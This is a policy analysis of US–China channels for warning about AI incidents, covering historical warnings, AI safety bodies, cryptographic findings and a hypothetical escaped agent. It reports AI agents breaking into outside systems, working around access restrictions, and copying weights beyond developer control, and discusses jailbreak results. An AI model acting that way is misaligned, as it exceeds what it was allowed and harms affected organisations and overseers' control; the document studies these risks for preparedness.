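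About a week before 3 January 2024, the United States warned Iran that ISIS-K was planning an attack. Two suicide bombers then killed 95 people in the city of Kerman (Madhani, *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*, 2024). The crowd had gathered to remember Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed four years earlier. The warning was specific about the location, and Iran Times (2024) suggests that Iran may have tried to use it. Iran denied receiving any such warning (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update, January 26, 2024*), so it isn't clear whether Iran's guards ignored the message or acted on it and failed.

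These cases can't show how often warnings prevent attacks, because an attack that follows a warning makes headlines, while a foiled plot may never become public. The 2017 success is well known largely because Putin thanked the United States for the warning.

### What made the difference

| Case | Source of the danger | What telling or cooperating would reveal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | A natural disease | Very little | Eradication |
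| Aralsk, 1971 | Probably a Soviet weapons test | A secret weapons programme | No report |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A Soviet reactor | A failure of design and management | Report after Sweden noticed |
| Nunn–Lugar | Possible theft of Soviet weapons | Poor security, already well known | Two decades of work |
| Tsarnaev, 2011 | A suspected militant | Russian eavesdropping | A thin warning, then silence |
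| St Petersburg, 2017 | A terrorist cell | Some American intelligence | Arrests |
| Kerman, 2024 | A terrorist group | Some American intelligence | Attack went ahead |
| Crocus, 2024 | A terrorist group | Some American intelligence | Putin dismissed the warning |

Who caused a danger best explains whether a government warns others about it at all. Washington warned even Iran about a plot by others, while Moscow hid its own accidents from countries that had done nothing to provoke it. Secrecy also mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because American agencies had sources to protect when they warned Russia and Iran. However, they could disclose a plot without describing how they had learned of it, and it is much harder to report an accident without revealing whose it was.

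When the sender leaves out the source, the receiver has less reason to believe the message. As with the hotline messages of June 1967, it helps if the receiver can check what it is told. The FSB could search suspects' homes in 2017, but in 2024 Russian officers apparently had less to check, and Putin's opinion of American motives mattered more.

### Which of these an AI accident resembles

If a terrorist used an AI model to plan an attack, the threat would come from a third party, so whichever government discovered the plot would probably warn the other. It is less certain that the other would believe the warning. If criminals stole a model, the threat would also come from a third party, but a warning would reveal that a national laboratory had failed to guard its most valuable software. This is more like the problem of poorly secured Soviet weapons, except that Russia was willing to discuss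 those because it received money, and there is no such money here.

An AI system that escaped from its own developer would be more like Chernobyl or Aralsk, because the government would have to admit a failure at home. It would also have to disclose something about its unreleased models. If the chance that it told the other side were only 0.1, instead of the illustrative 0.5, the channel's yearly saving would fall from $500 million to $100 million. That is still ten times the assumed running cost, but it would justify much smaller concessions to Beijing.

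Swedish scientists could detect Chernobyl's fallout and work out roughly where it had come from without Soviet help. A runaway AI model on rented computers might leave no such trail, and investigators could mistake it for an ordinary criminal hacker for days. Better ways to detect and trace runaway systems would make a notification agreement more useful, because a government has less reason to hide an accident that its rival will soon discover.

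The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents offers a reasonable template for reporting an AI emergency. A report could name the developer and the model instead of the nuclear facility, and could forecast which systems the model is likely to enter next instead of how the accident will develop. The exact location would be harder to give if copies were running in several countries. Deciding when an incident must be reported would be harder still, since governments can measure radiation against agreed safety limits but have no comparable scale for the danger of an escaped model.

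Fear of the consequences might also persuade a government to report. Moscow asked foreigners about graphite fires once it was struggling to put one out, and a government that could not stop a runaway model might likewise ask its rival for help. But it would probably try to deal with the problem alone first, and by the time it asked, the model could have spread to far more machines.

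## Technical contact between American and Chinese AI safety bodies

American and Chinese specialists have no agreed scale for the danger of an escaped AI model, so if one escaped, they would have to work out together how to assess how dangerous it was. Most of the specialists who could do this are employed by institutions that have had little contact with each other.

### What American agencies can test and stop

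The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier AI models than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. These agreements are voluntary. CAISI can make recommendations but can't license a model or block its release.

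CAISI's political position is weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

CAISI can test many Chinese models without asking permission, because Chinese developers usually publish them for download. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek could have used that finding to improve its safeguards. But Chinese officials are unlikely to see CAISI as a neutral laboratory, because it also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the commerce secretary,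 Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance.

Other American agencies test models for particular dangers. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, led by security agencies in coordination with CAISI. The order also encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release.

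The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, seems to have gained the most influence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

### What Chinese institutions can test and stop

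The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), often treated as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own. Its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing academy would be an awkward partner because the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025.

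The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most relevant testing. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. In an accompanying technical report, researchers set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, and tested Chinese and American models against them. No model crossed a red line, but most passed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also passed it for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now old, but the method still gives foreign specialists something specific to discuss.

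The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has authority that the laboratories lack. Companies need its clearance to offer generative AI services, and it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Communist Party commission that oversees the CAC, so the Asia Society expects the agency's threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and much of the agency's work concerns online content, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model can copy itself.

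China's nearest equivalent to an official list of frontier AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also introduced a system for grading risks.

| Body | Testing | Power over developers | Route to leaders |
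|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, by agreement with companies | None | Through the Commerce Department |
| NSA | Yes, much of it classified | Has slowed some releases | Through the director of national intelligence |
| CnAISDA | Only through its members | None | Influence of senior scholars |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | None | No formal role |
| CAC | Relies on technical bodies | Clears AI services | Through a party commission |
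| TC260 | No | Writes standards | Through the CAC |

### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society concludes that neither government has a single body that combines technical testing, knowledge of national security and industrial policy, diplomacy, and access to political leaders. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand the models best often lack the authority to give orders, and the officials who have that authority often can't evaluate a model.

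If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a Chinese company's model was copying itself to outside servers, it would have to persuade the CAC to order the company to shut down its service, and the CAC would have to persuade the Foreign Ministry to tell Washington. An American warning would similarly have to pass from a company to CAISI, then to the security agencies and whoever spoke to Beijing.

The analysis presents this gap as one reason AI diplomacy stalls, but accepts that mistrust remains fundamental. It cites the 2024 Geneva talks, which it says both sides staffed with generalists from diplomatic and security offices. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, count the Americans as technical experts. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation, handled technology policy at the White House and the State Department, so they knew the subject but did not run a testing laboratory.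 The Geneva talks are therefore better evidence for matching the two delegations than for any particular reform in Washington.

The gap has also narrowed on the American side since the Asia Society wrote. If VandeHei is right, the NSA now has both the skill to test models and some power to hold them back. But Chinese engineers could probably call the NSA less freely than any other American agency, because its work includes spying on China.

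### What contact has produced

According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists. China is also not a member of the main network through which governments compare methods for testing AI. That network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

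In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, network members tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found them somewhat weaker outside English. Chinese institutes had obvious expertise but were not members. There is no public record of a joint test by American and Chinese government bodies.

Parallel testing has gone further. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. This is encouraging because each side ran its own tests and didn't have to take the other's word. But this is one executive's comparison, and the results could be similar partly because both sides took tests from the same published research.

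Britain and Singapore have each brought American and Chinese specialists together. Britain invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where China and the United States signed the same declaration. Britain later held an AI dialogue with Beijing, which Elmgren and Koh note was co-chaired by Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI. But Britain's value as a go-between has fallen. In November 2026, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about Chinese use of AI for hacking, a Chinese spokeswoman said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in AI safety cooperation (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

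Singapore isn't part of an intelligence alliance against China, so it can work with both China and the United States more easily. In April 2025 it hosted American and Chinese researchers, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research called the Singapore Consensus. The list covers ways to assess a system's risks, build it safely and keep control of it after release, but it doesn't commit any laboratory to share results.

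Scientists have been more specific in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series that began at Ditchley Park, England, in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, participants called for national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of the most influential Chinese computer scientists, have signed the series' statements on red lines.

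Neither government has adopted the red lines as binding rules. The incident channel agreed in 2026 resembles part of the Venice proposal, but think tanks had suggested similar channels, and nobody has shown that the scientists' statement persuaded either leader. The meetings have more clearly produced a group of people who know each other and might pick up a warning that officials had missed, as Track II participants did in 2020 when they passed on China's fear of attack.

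### How specialists help when a report arrives

A brief alert might say that a model had "crossed a red line for self-replication". To judge it, the receiver needs to know what the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as success. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One laboratory could therefore report a 10% success rate and another 65% for the same model. Specialists who had compared methods beforehand would recognize the difference in method, but a duty officer might think the danger had grown sixfold.

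Agreed definitions of severity would help for the same reason. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a common notification template from existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. The Chinese grading system and the Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines are also public. But the June executive order makes the American benchmark for dangerous hacking ability secret, so US officials might be unable to tell Beijing how close a model was to the threshold.

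A specialist can also find flaws in a report by asking the right question, as Redfield did about the family clusters in Wuhan. After an AI accident, an experienced tester might ask whether a model had obtained passwords or only tried to guess them, because a model that had passwords could use them to keep spreading.

These skills mainly help meet the third of the four conditions for a useful message, that the receiver believes it. If regular technical contact raised the chance of belief from 0.5 to 0.7 in the illustrative calculation, the channel's yearly saving would rise from $500 million to $700 million. Such contact would help less with the first condition, because testers would still need permission to report a failure.

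### What a test can give away

Testing methods are sensitive because a good test for a dangerous ability contains some of the dangerous knowledge. A reader can learn which steps in designing a pathogen are difficult from the questions used to test whether a model can help. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Test results also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a rival would learn from a list of a government's tests which abilities that government is failing to check.

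Singer would therefore start with how to test models for extreme risks and how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. He would not let either side explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the risk. He also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or national security information. He rejects any deal that exchanges chips for safety commitments.

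Within these limits, the two sides can still share useful information, such as how long a red team works, how it scores answers and what result should delay a release. But without the prompts, the other side can't repeat the test. Both sides could instead run their own secret tests on the same freely downloadable model and exchange only their conclusions. If those conclusions differed widely, they would know that an alert from one might mislead the other.

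Access to models is a harder problem. Americans can download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't examine the strongest American ones, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it. Many in Washington would see that argument as a pretext for obtaining American technology. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, that is, using the models' answers to train their own. Beijing called the charge a smear (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A thorough safety test also requires thousands of answers from a model, so an American company might struggle to distinguish testing from distillation.

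The Asia Society suggests that talks on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to gain those abilities. It considers hacking much more sensitive, because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, the distillation of American models and American fears of intellectual property theft.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

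On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

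| When | Who learned of the findings | How |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | NSA and CAISI | Private talks with the companies |
| Around 2 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A confidential briefing |
| By 3 December | Britain's NCSC | Classified channels from its American partner |
| 2 December | The public | Statements by US agencies, without details |
| 5 December | The public | The companies' joint statement |

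The first discovery date is approximate because the companies have not published exact ones. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer as saying the discovery was new and valid.

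There is no public record that Washington told Beijing. Hu Dingkun (2026), writing in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 7 December, inferred from the plural "companies" and "discoveries" in the American statements that more than one firm had found more than one weakness. Hu also relied on posts by Cloudflare's chief executive, who advised people to assume that the problem affected everything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. Chinese officials may have known more than the newspaper did, but nothing in its account suggests that Washington had officially notified them.

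Anthropic had shared other cryptographic findings more widely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and said the attack affected no system in current use. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. The companies placed much tighter restrictions on the third set of findings, which concerned cryptography already in use.

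### Whether Washington should have told Beijing

The main reason to stay silent is that any useful detail could help an attacker. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If China learned which algorithms were weak and how to attack them, it might be able to read years of stored American traffic, and no later upgrade could protect messages it had already copied. The NSA also has an interest in reading Chinese communications, so a warning that prompted Beijing to replace its encryption could deprive the United States of intelligence.

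Beijing might not have believed a warning anyway. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). NSA advice to adopt new encryption could look like an attempt to steer China towards a system the agency could break. The Americans could have proved that an attack worked, without revealing how, by decoding a test message written by Chinese cryptographers. But that would require a practical attack, which the companies apparently don't have, and it would show Beijing what American models could do.

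The case for telling Beijing is that secrecy may not last. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers. Those were different flaws, so they don't show that China was about to repeat the American discovery. But if China does repeat it soon, the United States will have gained little from secrecy, and Chinese banks and hospitals will have had less time to prepare for criminals who find the same weakness.

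A private explanation might also have prevented a misunderstanding. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. Chinese officials had to interpret the same messages, and some may have wondered whether American spies could now read their communications.

Washington had good reason to keep the method and the names of the algorithms from Beijing, but much less reason to withhold the 2 December statement until publication. Sending it a few hours early, with the name of someone who could answer questions, would have disclosed only what was about to become public, and it would have given both sides practice. Still, a few hours' notice would hardly have helped Chinese engineers, because upgrades take much longer. Britain's deadline for upgrading its highest-priority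 systems is the end of 2030, and even Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027.

The discovery doesn't fit the incident channel neatly either. It probably wouldn't meet Elmgren and Koh's threshold, because the weaknesses had always existed and nobody is known to have exploited them, but it might meet Bessent's broader test.

Ordinary software flaws are easier to share. In September 2026, programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. WeChat's owner could check such a claim against its own code and fix any flaw without waiting for anyone else to act. If the two governments want to practise exchanging technical warnings, such flaws would be a safer start than weaknesses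 in the encryption that protects their secrets.

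## What a warning could do when an AI system is out of control

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Unlike a flaw in WeChat, which stays in place while engineers work on it, an agent could keep spreading while officials decide whether to tell another government about it.

Suppose such an agent escapes from a company's test environment. It rents computing power over the internet, starts copies of itself on machines in the other country and begins breaking into businesses there, though nobody ordered it to. For a warning to help, someone has to notice, the company has to tell its government, and the government has to decide to tell its rival. People there then have to receive the message, judge it and act on it.

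What a warning could do depends largely on where the model is running. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into outside systems, but it found that none had copied itself out. In such cases the developer can stop the model on its own servers without asking anyone, so a warning would mostly help with cleaning up and explaining. The scenario here is harder because the agent has copied its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, onto machines the developer doesn't control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by its severity and how long it persists, and copied weights make it much more likely to persist.

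### An escape from an American company

| Step | Who acts | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's security staff, or the victims | Hours | Months |
| Company's report | Executives and lawyers | The same day | A month |
| Decision to notify | The White House, advised by security agencies | Hours | Never |
| Receipt | A duty officer in Beijing | Minutes | A day or two |
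| Technical judgement | China's AI regulator, the CAC, and its specialists | Hours | Several days |
| Action | Chinese cloud companies and network operators | Hours | Weeks |

The faster times are guesses for two governments that have prepared. The slower times draw on comparable incidents from 2026, where there are any.

Developers have often been slow to notice break-ins by their AI systems. According to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI learned that its agent had broken into Hugging Face only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in that the company didn't find until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts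 and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

These delays are probably longer than they would be in a large escape, because copies attacking many businesses at once would attract attention. But the victims might well be the first to notice, as at Hugging Face. The first useful message could then be Beijing asking whether the agent was American. That question could save days, because the developer would know which records to check. Bessent's plan, in which each government gives notice of incidents involving its own models, doesn't obviously provide for such questions.

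The breach of the Australian Medicare portal is the best-documented example of the later steps. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

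The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine to pass the report upwards. A perfect line between Washington and Canberra could have saved at most those last nine days.

OpenAI waited the 29 days partly because it wanted to finish investigating before it gave the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies on the company's statement and on reporting by the Guardian. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. A two-line notice in August, with details to follow, would have been better. A brief, early notice to Beijing would also be better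 than a late, detailed one, since the first report of any emergency will be incomplete.

Anthropic was about as slow to report a much smaller incident. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip among the site's spam. There is little reason to hurry over a harmless mistake like this, but the delay shows how long a developer can take to tell an organisation what its model has done there.

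Once the White House knows, it has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. An agent copying itself across two countries would presumably rank near the top. The scale would help more in the first days of an incident, when officials have one odd finding and don't know what it means.

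European officials ran into this problem in exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they had a national crisis. They also depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

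The exercises dealt with misuse by criminals, and their participants came from three allied countries, so they are only indirect evidence about the United States and China. But if an agent escaped, officials would depend on its developer at least as much, because nobody else would know what the agent had been doing before it got out.

An American president would have another reason to hesitate. If copies of an unreleased American model were on rented servers in China, the most useful warning would identify those servers, but this would also reveal to Beijing where to find one of the most valuable files in the American AI industry. Some advisers would surely prefer to try to shut the copies down quietly, which would look to China like a cyberattack if its engineers noticed.

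Receiving the warning is the easiest step to fix. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. If an agent doubled its copies every day, it would have nearly three times as many after that long. A duty officer with a dedicated line could cut the delay to minutes.

The technical assessment took longer. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after the email, and according to Bot Mutiny's timeline, it first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. The notice had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Chinese specialists would want to question the American developer directly, and a channel that connected only diplomats would slow them down.

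### Reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines could shorten the second step, in which the company tells a government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares American and European deadlines. The table adds China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which are not specific to AI.

| Rules | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
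| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure, four for most other network operators | In force since November 2025 |

The American reporting deadlines are counted from when the developer discovers the incident. If New York's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August. California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the company's email. Neither rule would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

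The definitions leave a bigger gap. California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, though its law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that had spread to hundreds of Chinese servers without hurting anyone might fall outside both provisions. Reports under the American laws also go to state agencies, which don't run foreign policy. California's emergency office might pass a report on to Washington quickly, but no federal law yet sets a deadline for telling the officials who would have to warn Beijing.

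Faster reporting doesn't guarantee a faster response, either. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. In the experts' experience, incidents mostly came to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits, and much of the capacity to respond existed only on paper. Regulators often lacked the expertise to interpret what a developer told them, or the authority to act on it.

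### An escape from a Chinese company

If the developer were Chinese, the second step could in principle go much faster. Most companies with a serious cybersecurity incident must tell the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours. But China wrote those rules mainly for hacked and broken networks. A company in Hangzhou whose agent was causing trouble on servers in Virginia could decide that it didn't have to report anything because its own network was working normally.

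China also has emergency guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. That would help companies notice problems in the services they offer to customers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got loose during testing and evaluation, which guidelines for public services might not cover. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, though regulators could extend them to catastrophes.

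The next step could take days, because local officials might withhold the news, as with SARS, or send Beijing conflicting reports, as in 2001. The more powerful the company, the harder it would be for anyone to tell the leadership that the company had lost control of its best model.

On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department receive notices and that the testers at CAISI supply the expertise. The department has relevant experience because it already runs the American end of the missile-notification link with Moscow. Elmgren and Koh also outline an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

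CAISI might already have downloaded a copy of the model named in a Chinese notice, which would greatly help American engineers judge the warning. But the model's wide availability would also be the main difficulty, because many American businesses run Chinese models lawfully. Finding the model's file on a server would not prove that anything was wrong, so investigators would have to look for signs of what the agent was doing.

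Getting American officials to believe the notice would be harder, since they might take it for a cover story. They would have less reason to suspect this if it arrived before they had found the agent themselves, because a government trying to hide an attack would be unlikely to alert the victim. The same notice sent a week after the first break-ins would be much less convincing.

### What a message could do

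At its simplest, a message could tell the other side that nobody ordered the break-ins. An American AI agent inside Chinese hospital systems would look much like an American cyberattack, and Beijing might retaliate before its engineers had finished their analysis. The assurance would be more credible if it included details that the recipients could check.

Those details could include the network addresses the agent had used, the accounts it had opened and the digital fingerprints of its files. Network operators could search for them without trusting the sender. The agent might change its addresses within hours, so the sender would have to keep updating the list.

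Only the developer could supply some of the most useful facts, such as what the agent had been told to do. The Medicare agent first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body and turned to Services Australia when that failed. Someone who knew about the first attempt would also have needed to know that the agent was researching medical spending to make a decent guess at the second. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour, including a model working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. A warning that named the agent's task would help defenders decide which systems to check first.

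The government sending a message could also ask the other to have cloud companies shut off the machines the agent was using. This is promising for the largest models, which need several specialised chips and so can't run on home computers as an ordinary computer worm can. Most of those chips are in data centres owned by a fairly small number of companies. Chinese regulators could probably get an answer from the big Chinese providers within hours. American officials have less power to give orders, but American cloud companies can cut off customers who use their machines to attack others. The request would work less well for small models, or for copies in third countries where neither government could act.

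The two governments could also agree on what to tell the public. If Washington called the agent a minor malfunction while Beijing called it an American attack, each would find it harder to back down later. Officials in the European exercises found that specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. Hospitals in both countries would need much the same advice, so a joint text should be fairly easy to write.

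### What it could not do

A warning could not get the weights back. Anyone who had found a copy could have made another, and neither government could prove to the other that it had deleted every copy. This matters most if the weights of a secret American model are in China. If the developer had already published the weights, there would be no secret left to protect, but people could still stop the copies that were causing harm.

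A channel also can't provide a way to stop the system if nobody has one. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an escaped system, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that there has been very little work on how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework divides the response into containing the system and neutralising the threat, and adds resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

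A country can build resilience alone, which is a clear advantage over a warning line. A hospital that can treat patients while its network is down will cope better with an escaped agent whether or not China sends a warning. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life. If they do, such preparation would be useful far more often than an emergency line.

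A warning could also come too late. In Ruhl's scenario, the two governments may have only minutes to act, and every step in the Medicare affair took longer than that. If an agent could do most of its damage in an hour, a message would arrive too late to prevent most of the harm and could only explain what had happened.

The illustrative calculation assumed that half of the loss would still be avoidable when a message arrived. If delays inside the company and its own government cut that share to 5%, the channel's yearly saving would fall from $500 million to $50 million, and a better line to Beijing would do little to restore it. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for them to mature would take too long. They are right that there is no need to wait, but going by the Australian figures, an extra dollar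 would do more good spent on noticing escapes and reporting them at home.

### Whether a government would admit its own laboratory's failure

Companies have a mixed record of admitting failures. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Anthropic published its own account of the false police tip and other incidents after briefing the White House on those that involved American government agencies.

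At least one government body has also disclosed problems in its own tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents being evaluated by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions against real people and systems, according to the institute. Disclosing this took some honesty, but the models were American, the institute was addressing the public, and Britain gave no rival an advantage by speaking.

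An admission to Beijing or Washington would be harder to make. In the European exercises, acting against a state-backed company meant admitting a government failure and turning on a national asset. The United States and China both treat their leading AI companies as national assets. The developer's lawyers would also object, because victims might use an official notice in court. The EU code addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the terms of the incident channel could include the same sentence at no expense.

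Delaying a warning can also anger the affected country's government. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Australia is a close American ally, and the breach caused no known harm to patients. The Chinese government would be far angrier to learn that the US government had known for a month about an AI agent in Chinese hospitals.

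A government could not expect to hide such an agent for long if copies were running on the other side's servers. Engineers who found a copy could test it and compare it with known models, and would probably work out who made it within days or weeks. That gives a government more reason to warn the other side than Moscow had in the first hours after Chernobyl, but officials in trouble often hope for a few days to fix the problem quietly first.

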